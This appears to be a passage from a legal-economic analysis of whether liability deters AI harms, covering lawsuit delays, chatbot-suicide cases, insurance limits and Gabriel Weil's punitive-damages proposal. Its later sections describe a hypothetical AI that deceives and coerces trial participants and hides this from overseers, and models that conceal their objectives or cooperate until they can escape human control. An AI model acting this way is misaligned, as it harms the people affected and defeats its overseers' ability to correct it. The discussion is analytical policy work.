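The delay matters less when a court's finding is about how the company works than when it is about a single model. If the finding is that one model flattered its users too much, it may come several models too late to be useful. A finding that the company cut its safety testing short to meet a release date would still be relevant, because the company could do the same thing with the next model.

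### A model of delayed correction

A simple equation shows why a delay does more damage when the problem grows quickly:

x′(t) = a x(t) − K x(t − T)

Let x be the amount by which a hazard exceeds a tolerable level, for example the extra injuries per month that a developer's models are expected to cause. The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes. Without outside correction, x grows at the rate a. The last term is the correction, which has strength K and responds to the hazard as it stood T months ago, because the courts have only now dealt with the harm from that time.

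With no delay, any K greater than a will shrink the hazard. With a delay, K can be too small or too large. If it is too small, the correction always responds to an older, smaller hazard and never catches up. If it is too large, the correction continues after the hazard has fallen, makes the developer excessively cautious, and then relaxes too far, with each swing larger than the one before.

Some values of K in between may still work. If the hazard doubles every four months and the delay is three months, K can be anything from just above a to about 2.4 times a. With a delay of five months, the upper limit falls to about 1.2 times a, and at about 5.8 months no value of K works.

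The general limit follows from the value of K at which the swings neither grow nor die away. If the swings have frequency ω, the equation requires a = K cos(ωT) and ω = K sin(ωT). Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives tan(ωT)/(ωT) = 1/(aT). The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle in radians, so the left-hand side is greater than 1 and aT must be less than 1. As aT approaches 1, ωT shrinks towards zero and the largest workable K falls to a, which is also the smallest workable K.

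The correction has to arrive before the hazard has grown by a factor of about 2.7, which takes 1.44 doublings. If the hazard doubles every year, the delay can be up to 1.44 years, but if it doubles every four months, the delay must be less than 5.8 months. A court that takes 33.7 months could stabilise a hazard only if its doubling time were longer than about 23 months. Even in the Southern District of Florida, which takes 16.4 months, the doubling time would have to be more than 11 months. Both calculations leave out the time before filing and after the verdict.

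Hazard need not grow with capability, however. Anthropic's four-month figure measures task length, and a model that can do longer tasks may also be better at recognising a suicidal user. Developers' own testing and patching also limit the hazard, so a is the growth that remains after these inner loops. If they work well enough, a could be close to zero or negative, and a court's delay would then do little harm.

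Courts' response to harm is also far from linear, since most injuries never lead to a suit, while a single case can end in an order to pay $25 billion. A court order can permanently change a company's conduct, whereas the correction in the equation fades as x falls, and the equation omits feedforward.

For these reasons the equation is no use as a forecast. But at least to the extent that liability works by feedback, it does give a reason to doubt that larger damages can make up for their delay, because raising K doesn't help once T is too long.

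### What moves faster than a judgment

Companies often change their products long before a court orders them to. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI and Character.AI introduced parental controls after families sued, and that OpenAI assembled a panel of health experts. OpenAI launched its parental controls at the end of September 2025, about a month after the Raines filed their suit and five and a half months after Adam died. Measured by that launch, the delay between harm and changed conduct was far shorter than any in the court statistics.

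The lawsuit probably contributed to the change, but it came with heavy press coverage and political attention, and it's hard to say how much each mattered. The speed may also reflect what OpenAI chose to change. Parental controls are relatively easy to add, and a company under public pressure has some reason to start with whatever it can announce soonest. But they do little for a teenager whose parents don't know he confides in a chatbot. Changing how the model behaves in a long conversation about suicide is closer to what the Raines' complaint is about.

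State attorneys general can also try to avoid most of the wait by seeking a court order before trial. Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI about three months after suing it. The judge still has to decide whether the evidence justifies such an order.

With yearly renewals, an insurer that learns of a claim waits at most 12 months to respond, and about six months on average if claims arrive evenly through the year. Both waits are well within the model's limit of 1.44 years for a hazard that doubles annually. For a hazard that doubles every four months, the limit is shorter, and even the average wait slightly exceeds it. An insurer can shorten the wait by asking for information between renewals or by writing shorter policies. Neither would help with a harm whose cause is still unknown, because the insurer would have no claim to respond to.

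## Does the prospect of liability change release decisions?

The prospect of a lawsuit can affect a developer's decision to release a model, even if the case would take three years to reach a jury. Damages can prevent a first accident only if the developer anticipates them. The standard theory of this effect comes largely from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, who set it out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). How well the theory describes hospitals, manufacturers or AI developers is much less clear.

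### What a precaution is worth to the company

In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on precautions. Call the spending x, the harm from an accident H, and the probability of an accident p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best when the company minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents:

x + p(x)H

The company, however, minimises what it expects to pay itself. Suppose it has a probability q of having to pay for an accident, the payment comes T years after the accident, and it discounts future money at a rate r. It will then minimise:

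x + q p(x)H / (1 + r)^T

If q is 1 and T is zero, the two formulas match, and a company that cares only about its own money takes exactly the precautions society would want.

Suppose a precaution costs $600,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $1 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But a company with a 30% chance of having to pay for the harm expects to save only $300,000. If payment comes four years later and the company discounts at 10% a year, that saving is worth about $205,000 today. Both amounts are less than the precaution costs, so the company declines it. To break even, it would need a 60% chance of having to pay at once, or an 88% chance of having to pay in four years.

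In California, a defendant in an injury case who turns down a formal settlement offer and then does worse at trial owes 10% annual interest from the date of the offer, which would roughly cancel the discount from any delay after that date.

These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule can give the company a stronger incentive to take the precaution. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing for the remaining 1% risk, so it avoids liability for all $2 million of expected harm rather than half. The break-even chance of having to pay falls to 30%, or 44% with the four-year wait. Much of this extra incentive disappears if the court requires proof that the precaution would have prevented the particular accident, since it would have prevented only half of them.

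The best-known evidence from medicine suggests that 30% could be too high. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and judged that negligent care had injured 280 of them. Eight of those 280 filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting the sample. A $100 million harm would interest lawyers far more than a typical hospital injury, so the rate for such a harm is surely higher. For AI-assisted fraud, however, it could be 1.5% or less, because many victims never learn that a model was involved.

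In theory, courts could make up for a low q by raising damages. A company that pays for 30% of its accidents would have the right incentive if it paid about 3.3 times the harm each time. This stops working once the multiplied damages exceed what the company owns.

### The price of waiting

For a developer, the most important precaution is often to delay a release, which can cost far more than $600,000. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's IPO prospectus. That is about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose most customers kept using Anthropic's existing models during a four-week delay, so that it lost only 5% of its revenue for those weeks. The delay would cost about $260 million.

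If a company has a 30% chance of paying damages, after a four-year wait, it saves about 20 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. Anthropic would need to prevent about $1.3 billion of expected harm for the savings in damages to cover the cost of delaying the release. Removing a 1% chance of a $126 billion disaster would prevent roughly that much, and $126 billion is close to Anthropic's total cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

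This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the costs of an accident other than damages. Customers may leave, regulators may intervene, and the company has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that slow litigation can strengthen the incentive, since companies dread years in court. A developer may also have to fix what it released. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, an opinion piece, quotes the prospectus as warning that Anthropic may discover new capabilities only after deployment and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". These costs make testing before release more attractive than damages alone would.

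A more basic difficulty is that Shavell's company knows p(x), so it can tell how much safer a precaution would make it. Developers often can't, and they may be getting worse at it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". However much a developer fears a lawsuit, it can't do the calculation if it doesn't know whether an extra month of testing would halve the risk or leave it unchanged.

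### What developers say about their reasons

Some of the best documentary evidence that legal risk changes a developer's conduct comes from Anthropic's use of books. The company had downloaded millions of pirated books, but it later became less keen to train its models on them "for legal reasons", according to evidence Judge William Alsup quoted in a June 2025 ruling in a suit by authors. In early 2024, months before the authors sued, it started buying printed books in bulk and scanning them, at a cost of many millions of dollars. This feedforward response was incomplete, because Anthropic kept the pirated copies. It eventually settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

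Copyright is close to an ideal case for Shavell's theory. Authors can find out that a company copied their books, and federal law allows them up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work without proof of loss. So q is high and the damages are large. Few people harmed by a model's behaviour are in such a strong position.

There is much less evidence about decisions to release a model. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a frontier model because it feared paying damages. Google came closest after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had more "reputational risk" than a startup if its chatbot gave wrong answers. His stated concern was reputation rather than liability, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public only a few months later, in March 2023.

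Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, discusses both lawsuits and release decisions but does not connect them very closely. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic expects it could face suits over harm its models cause and might be unable to insure itself adequately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing. In another passage, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that models could develop too fast for adequate safeguards and lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm.

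A prospectus is limited evidence. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to include every risk they can think of. Anthropic also has a reason to reassure those investors, and thezvi thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how two kinds of liability can conflict. Securities law gives a company a reason to publish dangers that tort law can give it a reason not to write down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets. After that disclosure, Anthropic would struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen a similar attack.

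David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, has claimed that liability is already shaping the companies' plans. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, he wrote that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack (The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). Sacks cites no inside knowledge, and he was arguing against new regulation, which is easier to oppose if liability already restrains developers. In the same post he offered a second explanation, that customers prefer reliable models to powerful but unpredictable ones, which would lead companies to behave in much the same way.

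Even lawsuits may never settle whether the prospect of liability changes release decisions. A developer that asks its lawyers whether a release is too risky can usually keep their advice out of discovery, because the law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to see the documents most likely to show that liability influenced a release.

### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

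There is much better evidence of changes after a release. OpenAI launched parental controls after the Raines sued, one of several changes that it and Character.AI made for minors and people in distress.

| Date | Change | Recent pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces new safety measures for minors and a reminder after an hour of use | Megan Garcia sues the same day |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate, more restrictive model for under-18s | Two Texas families had sued on 9 December |
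| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI promises stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services | The Raines sue the same day; 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies the day before |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry; Matthew Raine had testified to the Senate |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 gives 65–80% fewer inadequate replies to users in distress | California had enacted a law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier |
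| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | Three more families had sued in September; senators had proposed a ban the day before |

The first three rows are weaker evidence that lawsuits work than they appear. Character.AI must have been working on its separate model for teenagers before the Texas families sued, because a company can't build one in three days. The suit may have affected only the timing of the announcement. OpenAI's post of 26 August also described work it had already finished. Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that OpenAI said GPT-5, released earlier that month, flattered users less and led to less emotional reliance than GPT-4o.

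Work that a company does before it is sued could still be a response to the prospect of liability. By August 2025, Garcia's suit against Character Technologies was ten months old and most of it had survived a motion to dismiss, so OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to expect a similar suit. If OpenAI acted on that expectation, Garcia's suit led to improvements in ChatGPT before anyone had sued OpenAI over a death.

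Meta is a rough comparison with OpenAI. On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children, and a senator opened an investigation. About two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers. It made much the same kind of change as OpenAI, about as quickly, without a lawsuit over a chatbot death to prompt it. Press and political pressure can evidently be enough, though Meta was already defending thousands of social media cases and so had reason to fear liability.

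The biggest change was Character.AI's decision to exclude minors from open-ended chat, for which the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia had sued a year earlier, and her suit may have helped to produce both. If so, it makes little sense to single out one of the three as the real cause.

Customers don't always push towards safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in early August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, for paying customers. In October, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, but now had new tools to manage the problem and would relax the restrictions for adults. Rasmussen's account of drift would also predict this relaxation once the immediate pressure eased.

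The lawsuits probably sped up these changes and may have strengthened some of them. None of the changes held back a frontier model, and none dealt with the use of models for weapons or cyberattacks.

### Evidence from hospitals and manufacturers

Researchers have studied doctors more closely than any other group that faces liability. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) compared elderly heart patients in states that limited malpractice liability with patients in states that did not. Spending on the patients fell by 5% to 9% after the limits, and the patients fared no worse. *Defensive Medicine* (Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, 2019) looked at American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty can't sue over their treatment but family members treated there can. Doctors' immunity from suit lowered spending on inpatients by about 5%,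 with no measurable harm to the patients.

Both results suggest that liability changes what doctors do without making patients safer, because doctors order tests and treatments that mostly protect themselves. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states that capped part of malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that didn't. Preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after the caps, as Shavell's theory predicts, which suggests that liability does make patients safer. But Frakes and Anupam Jena had looked for a similar effect in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016) and had not found one.

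*First Do No Harm?* (Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod, 2008), a study of American births from 1989 to 2001, may help explain the disagreement. It found that complications rose where states capped damages and fell where states ended a rule that could make one defendant pay for another's share of the blame. Ending that rule made careless doctors pay more for their own mistakes, so the effect of liability may depend heavily on whether it falls on the person who could have taken more care.

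The evidence that liability makes consumer products safer is thin, and Shavell is one of the main sceptics. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), he and Mitchell Polinsky reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine and found no good evidence that liability had made any of them safer. They argue that for widely sold products, regulation and the fear of losing customers already provide most of the pressure for safety. Since 1994, federal law has largely shielded the makers of small aircraft from suits once a plane is 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely when planes passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots who could no longer sue the maker took more care.

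Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for frontier AI. Customers can punish a developer whose model gives them bad advice, but they have much less reason to leave one whose model helps somebody attack a stranger. Regulation of frontier models is also far less developed than regulation of aircraft or vaccines. Liability is needed more where the victims are neither customers nor protected by a regulator. That doesn't show it will be effective, and none of these studies concerns an industry that replaces its product every few months.

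### How liability can make things worse

The prospect of liability can discourage companies from analyzing risks. In July 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned when the fuel tank of their Chevrolet Malibu exploded. The plaintiffs' lawyers relied on a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer had estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. In an experiment reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, even when the analysis was sound. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to do no such analysis, or at least not to put it in writing.

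The same reasoning applies to testing and monitoring. The Raines can cite the flags on Adam's messages only because OpenAI's monitoring system produced them. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell argues that a strictly liable company gains from learning about its risks, because it pays for accidents whether or not it knew about them. Under negligence, the incentive depends on whether the court asks what the company knew or what it should have known. California's failure-to-warn rule partly takes the second approach.

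Fixing a product after an accident can also look like an admission that it was unsafe. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. In 1974, however, the California Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't cover strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a defect in place and invite more suits just to keep evidence from one jury. That reasoning seems right for a company as exposed to lawsuits as OpenAI. The ruling means the Raines may be able to show a jury OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible.

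Liability can also drive useful products off the market. Merrell Dow stopped making Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in 1983 because of suits claiming it caused birth defects. Research did not support the claims, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. The price of the whooping cough vaccine rose from less than 50 cents a dose in 1982 to more than $11 in 1986, as suits multiplied and manufacturers left, until Congress set up a separate compensation scheme. Chatbot companies face a similar imbalance, because relatives can sue over a conversation that ended in a death, but a teenager who would have found some comfort in a chatbot has no claim against a company that excludes him.

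Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) found that liability raised manufacturers' research spending relative to sales by about 15% at average liability costs, and reduced it only where those costs were very high.

For catastrophic risk, liability's worst distortion may be that it draws developers' attention to harms that someone can sue over. The hard refusals over copyrighted material that the Raines cite may be an example, since publishers sued OpenAI in 2023, nearly two years before the Raines did. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some harms, such as election interference, don't clearly injure any particular person, and that others are spread over too many victims for any of them to sue. A near miss has no victim, so nobody can sue over it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against its use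 in making biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help. It did so under its own safety policy, although there was no likely plaintiff.

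## Can damages deter harms too large to pay for?

A court can't collect more than a company has. A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it may cause, and even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. In Shavell's model, what the company expects to pay rises with the harm, H. Once H exceeds the company's assets, A, the payment stops rising, so (leaving aside delay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit) the company minimises:

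x + p(x) × min(H, A)

Suppose a company has $50 billion of assets and its model might do $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the company. A precaution that cuts the harm to $500 billion is worth nothing to the company, because it would lose its $50 billion either way.

Limited assets can also make a company more careful. Trout describes an argument by the economist Randolph Beard that a company facing bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money its victims would otherwise get after an accident. But this effect matters only if an accident is fairly likely, so it does little to prevent rare catastrophes.

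Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) provides decent evidence that the problem is real. It found that when Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds against environmental damage, about 6% of them left the market at once, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution outcomes improved sharply. Frontier developers are much richer than these drillers, but they could also cause much larger harms.

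### What a developer could pay

In December 2025, Trout estimated that no company could assemble more than about $20 billion in commercial liability coverage, even by combining several policies. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all of it.

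He was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion themselves. He thought many startups would go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive only if investors gave them more money.

Those judgments rest on figures from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from its roughly $126 billion of cash and short-term investments, unless it has already committed the money to chips and data centres. OpenAI could probably raise $20 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking those terms in September.

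So the leading developers are probably not judgment-proof for a $20 billion harm. But Trout chose that figure because insurers might be able to cover it, and it is small compared with the catastrophes people fear from AI. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. At that value, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion harm, 500 times Trout's ceiling.

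A catastrophe would wipe out much of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation even if nobody sued. If lost customers and regulatory action would erase $1 trillion, liability can threaten only the remaining $400 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore adds less to a developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe when more of its value would be lost anyway.

Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem, though he argued the opposite in earlier work. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. His gut feeling is that they wouldn't, because they believe they are in a race that will decide the future of humanity. If he's right, making developers richer or better insured would change their behavior less than the formula suggests.

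Courts may also award less than a developer could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most developed proposal for getting around this limit. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues for charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused harm too large to pay for, the developer would pay for both the actual harm and the larger risk it took.

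The proposal starts with strict liability because Weil thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or needed to make the trip. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests before releasing a model, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. If nobody knows how to make the model safe, the plaintiff may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury.

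Weil therefore wants courts or legislatures to class training and releasing powerful, poorly understood AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives. He considers this a modest extension of the law but doesn't expect courts to make it unprompted. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that it's conceivable, but note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually don't apply the rule for them to the maker of a dangerous object after selling it. The rule may therefore suit a model that escapes during testing better than one the public already uses.

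Under strict liability, the developer still pays only for harm that has happened, up to the limit of its assets. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) relies on punitive damages to address the harm this leaves out. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total.

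The system was evidently misaligned with its operators' aims, and they were lucky to find out this way. Suppose a jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told the podcaster Daniel Filan that some of this money need not go to the plaintiffs, because its purpose is deterrence.

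### Working out the charge

The full formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award, S, would be:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's decision, assessed at the time of that decision. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected compensable harm from the same decision.

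The last fraction assigns more of the charge to the injuries that reveal most about the larger danger. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if halving the expected injury would halve that risk, and 0.2 if doing so would cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

Suppose N is $100 million and a system is certain to cause two injuries of equal size. It deceives one patient, which scores 1, and miscalculates another patient's dose, which scores 0.2. The average score is 0.6, so the deceived patient receives about $83 million in punitive damages and the other receives about $17 million, which add up to N.

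Most incidents are not certain, however. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of an incident that does $10 million of harm. N is again $100 million, and CT, the expected compensable harm, is $1 million. If the incident happens, CP / CT is 10, and the punitive charge is $1 billion, or 100 times the compensation. A 1 in 10 chance of paying $1 billion costs the developer $100 million in expectation, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

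Weil's account is inconsistent here. He defines CT as expected harm, but then says that estimating it mostly means working out how much harm the system has done. That would make CT $10 million in this example and reduce the charge to $100 million, which the developer would have only a 1 in 10 chance of paying. His clinical trial example has the same problem. The $2 billion charge is right only if the developer was sure to face it. If the chance was 1 in 10, the charge should have been $20 billion.

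### The limits on punitive damages

Current American law would block most of these awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which is hard to show if a developer took the usual precautions. A plaintiff might argue that releasing a model despite a known chance of catastrophe is reckless in itself, especially when the developer has warned investors about human extinction. Weil instead wants to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, though he told Filan that courts are unlikely to agree. Many states also cap punitive damages by statute. Florida's usual cap is three times compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater.

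The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had awarded a doctor $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. The state's supreme court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court still found the award grossly excessive, at 500 times the compensation. The Court told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the award and the actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

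In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court came closer to setting a numerical limit on punitive damages. Utah's supreme court had approved $145 million in punitive damages and $1 million in compensation against an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customer. The US Supreme Court overturned the award and said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was well above single digits. It allowed for exceptions, such as when very bad conduct causes only a small financial loss.

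In the example above, a limit of nine times the compensation would reduce the $1 billion charge to $90 million. With a 1 in 10 chance of paying it, the developer would expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages for imposing a $100 million risk. This would provide some incentive, but less than a tenth of what the full charge would provide.

An older case gives Weil some support. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm had it succeeded. The main opinion borrowed a state court's example of a man who fires into a crowd and breaks only a pair of glasses. Few people would base his punishment on the price of the glasses, and much the same reasoning applies to a warning incident.

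*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an obstacle to Weil's formula. It held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who aren't party to the case, and added that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* was potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost no one who would die in an AI catastrophe is a party to the lawsuit over the clinical trial. A jury could still consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the developer was, but Weil's formula bases the award on that danger.

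Weil suggests that a legislature might overcome the constitutional problem by telling developers in advance what they could owe. This would help with *Gore*, which was partly about fair notice, but it wouldn't obviously help with *Williams*. The legislature might do better to make the charge a civil penalty payable to the state. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the state could at least claim to act for all the people the developer put at risk.

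### Will there be a warning incident?

Probably the most serious objection to Weil's scheme is that a system might give no sign of trouble until it causes a catastrophe, so no court would have had reason to make its developer pay damages beforehand. Weil accepts much of this objection. He told Filan that the scheme doesn't need many warning incidents, or strictly any, as long as developers expect that one would probably come before a catastrophe. If they expect none, they have little to fear from punitive damages.

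How common the incidents need to be depends on what the developer can pay. Let p be the chance of a warning incident and q the chance of a catastrophe that does harm H. The expected uninsurable harm is qH, so the charge for each incident has to be qH / p. The developer can pay only if this is no more than its assets:

H ≤ A × (p / q)

The ratio p / q is the number of warning incidents to expect for each catastrophe. Weil gives the same rule in *Your AI Breaks It?*, using the largest insurable loss in place of A. He says punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times that loss if there are 1,000 incidents per catastrophe, but probably aren't enough if there are only 10. With Trout's $20 billion ceiling, the limit would be $20 trillion in the first case and $200 billion in the second.

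Damages could not come close to covering the risk of extinction on these numbers. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion harm, even if future generations count for nothing. A company with $50 billion could pay the share of that harm charged to each warning incident only if such incidents were at least 1.6 million times as likely as extinction. For Weil's example of a system with a one in a million chance of causing extinction, the charge would be at least $80 billion, even if a warning incident were certain.

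The ratio could also fall as models improve. Weil's trial system gets caught because its only goal is to complete the trial, or because it doesn't understand its situation. He recognises that a more capable system might cooperate until it could break free of human control. Filan suggested that the scheme might deter least where systems are good enough to avoid detection. Weil replied that some of them would still try to break free too early and fail, and that a developer can't be sure in advance which kind it has built. He admitted that nobody knows how often such early failures would happen.

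### Hiding the symptoms

A developer could also respond by making warning incidents rarer without making catastrophe less likely. For instance, it might train a model not to deceive trial participants but leave the underlying cause of the deception in place. In an online discussion of the proposal, Weil called this a potential Goodhart problem, meaning that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

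His formula partly solves this problem if CT is expected harm. Suppose the developer in the earlier example cuts the chance of an incident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The charge for an incident rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, so the expected punitive bill is still $100 million. The developer can expect to pay less ordinary compensation, but it has to reduce N to lower the punitive bill.

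This works only while the developer can pay the higher charge. A developer with $50 billion of assets can profit by making incidents rarer than about 1 in 500. It can also profit by eliminating them entirely, as Weil acknowledges. The formula also requires the jury to know how likely an incident was. If the developer has reduced the chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but the jury believes it was still 1 in 10, the jury will set the charge ten times too low.

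### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Juries already put figures on pain and suffering, which have no market price either. Estimating the chance that a particular model would have caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe is much harder, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of thousands. Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a lower bound for N.

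Weil's main reply is that regulators face the same difficulty. Any rule that makes developers pay for safety depends on an estimate of the risk's size, and regulators have to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen one system fail. The jury does have an advantage, but it is limited because the award is supposed to reflect what a reasonable developer would have thought before the release. The jury has to use the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, without letting hindsight inflate the risk. Some of the best evidence would also come from the developer's own evaluations, which gives the developer another reason not to test too thoroughly for dangers.

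He also argues that juries needn't be precise, because deterrence depends on the payment developers expect, and random errors would roughly cancel out. But the errors cancel only if the developer can afford the highest awards. Suppose the right charge is $10 billion, and one jury in ten awards $100 billion while the others award nothing. The average award is correct, but a company with $50 billion would pay only $5 billion on average. So for the largest risks, noisy juries would deter too little even if they were unbiased.

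The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler calculation, which he calls "foom liability", after the slang for a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI capability. As Filan and Weil describe it, a court would check for features associated with AI that could kill everyone, such as self-improvement, and multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each one present. With a factor of 3, two features would multiply the damages by 9, and six by 729.

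Hanson wanted his checklist to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubted that it would, because many of the features are matters of degree and a court would still have to decide, for example, whether a system was self-improving enough to count. He also objected that weighting the features equally is arbitrary. Hanson's formula would be easier for a developer to predict, but its result has no fixed connection to the size of the risk. Filan suggested a compromise in which experts would spend a year designing a simple formula that approximates Weil's. Weil liked the idea but thought the necessary technical knowledge didn't yet exist.

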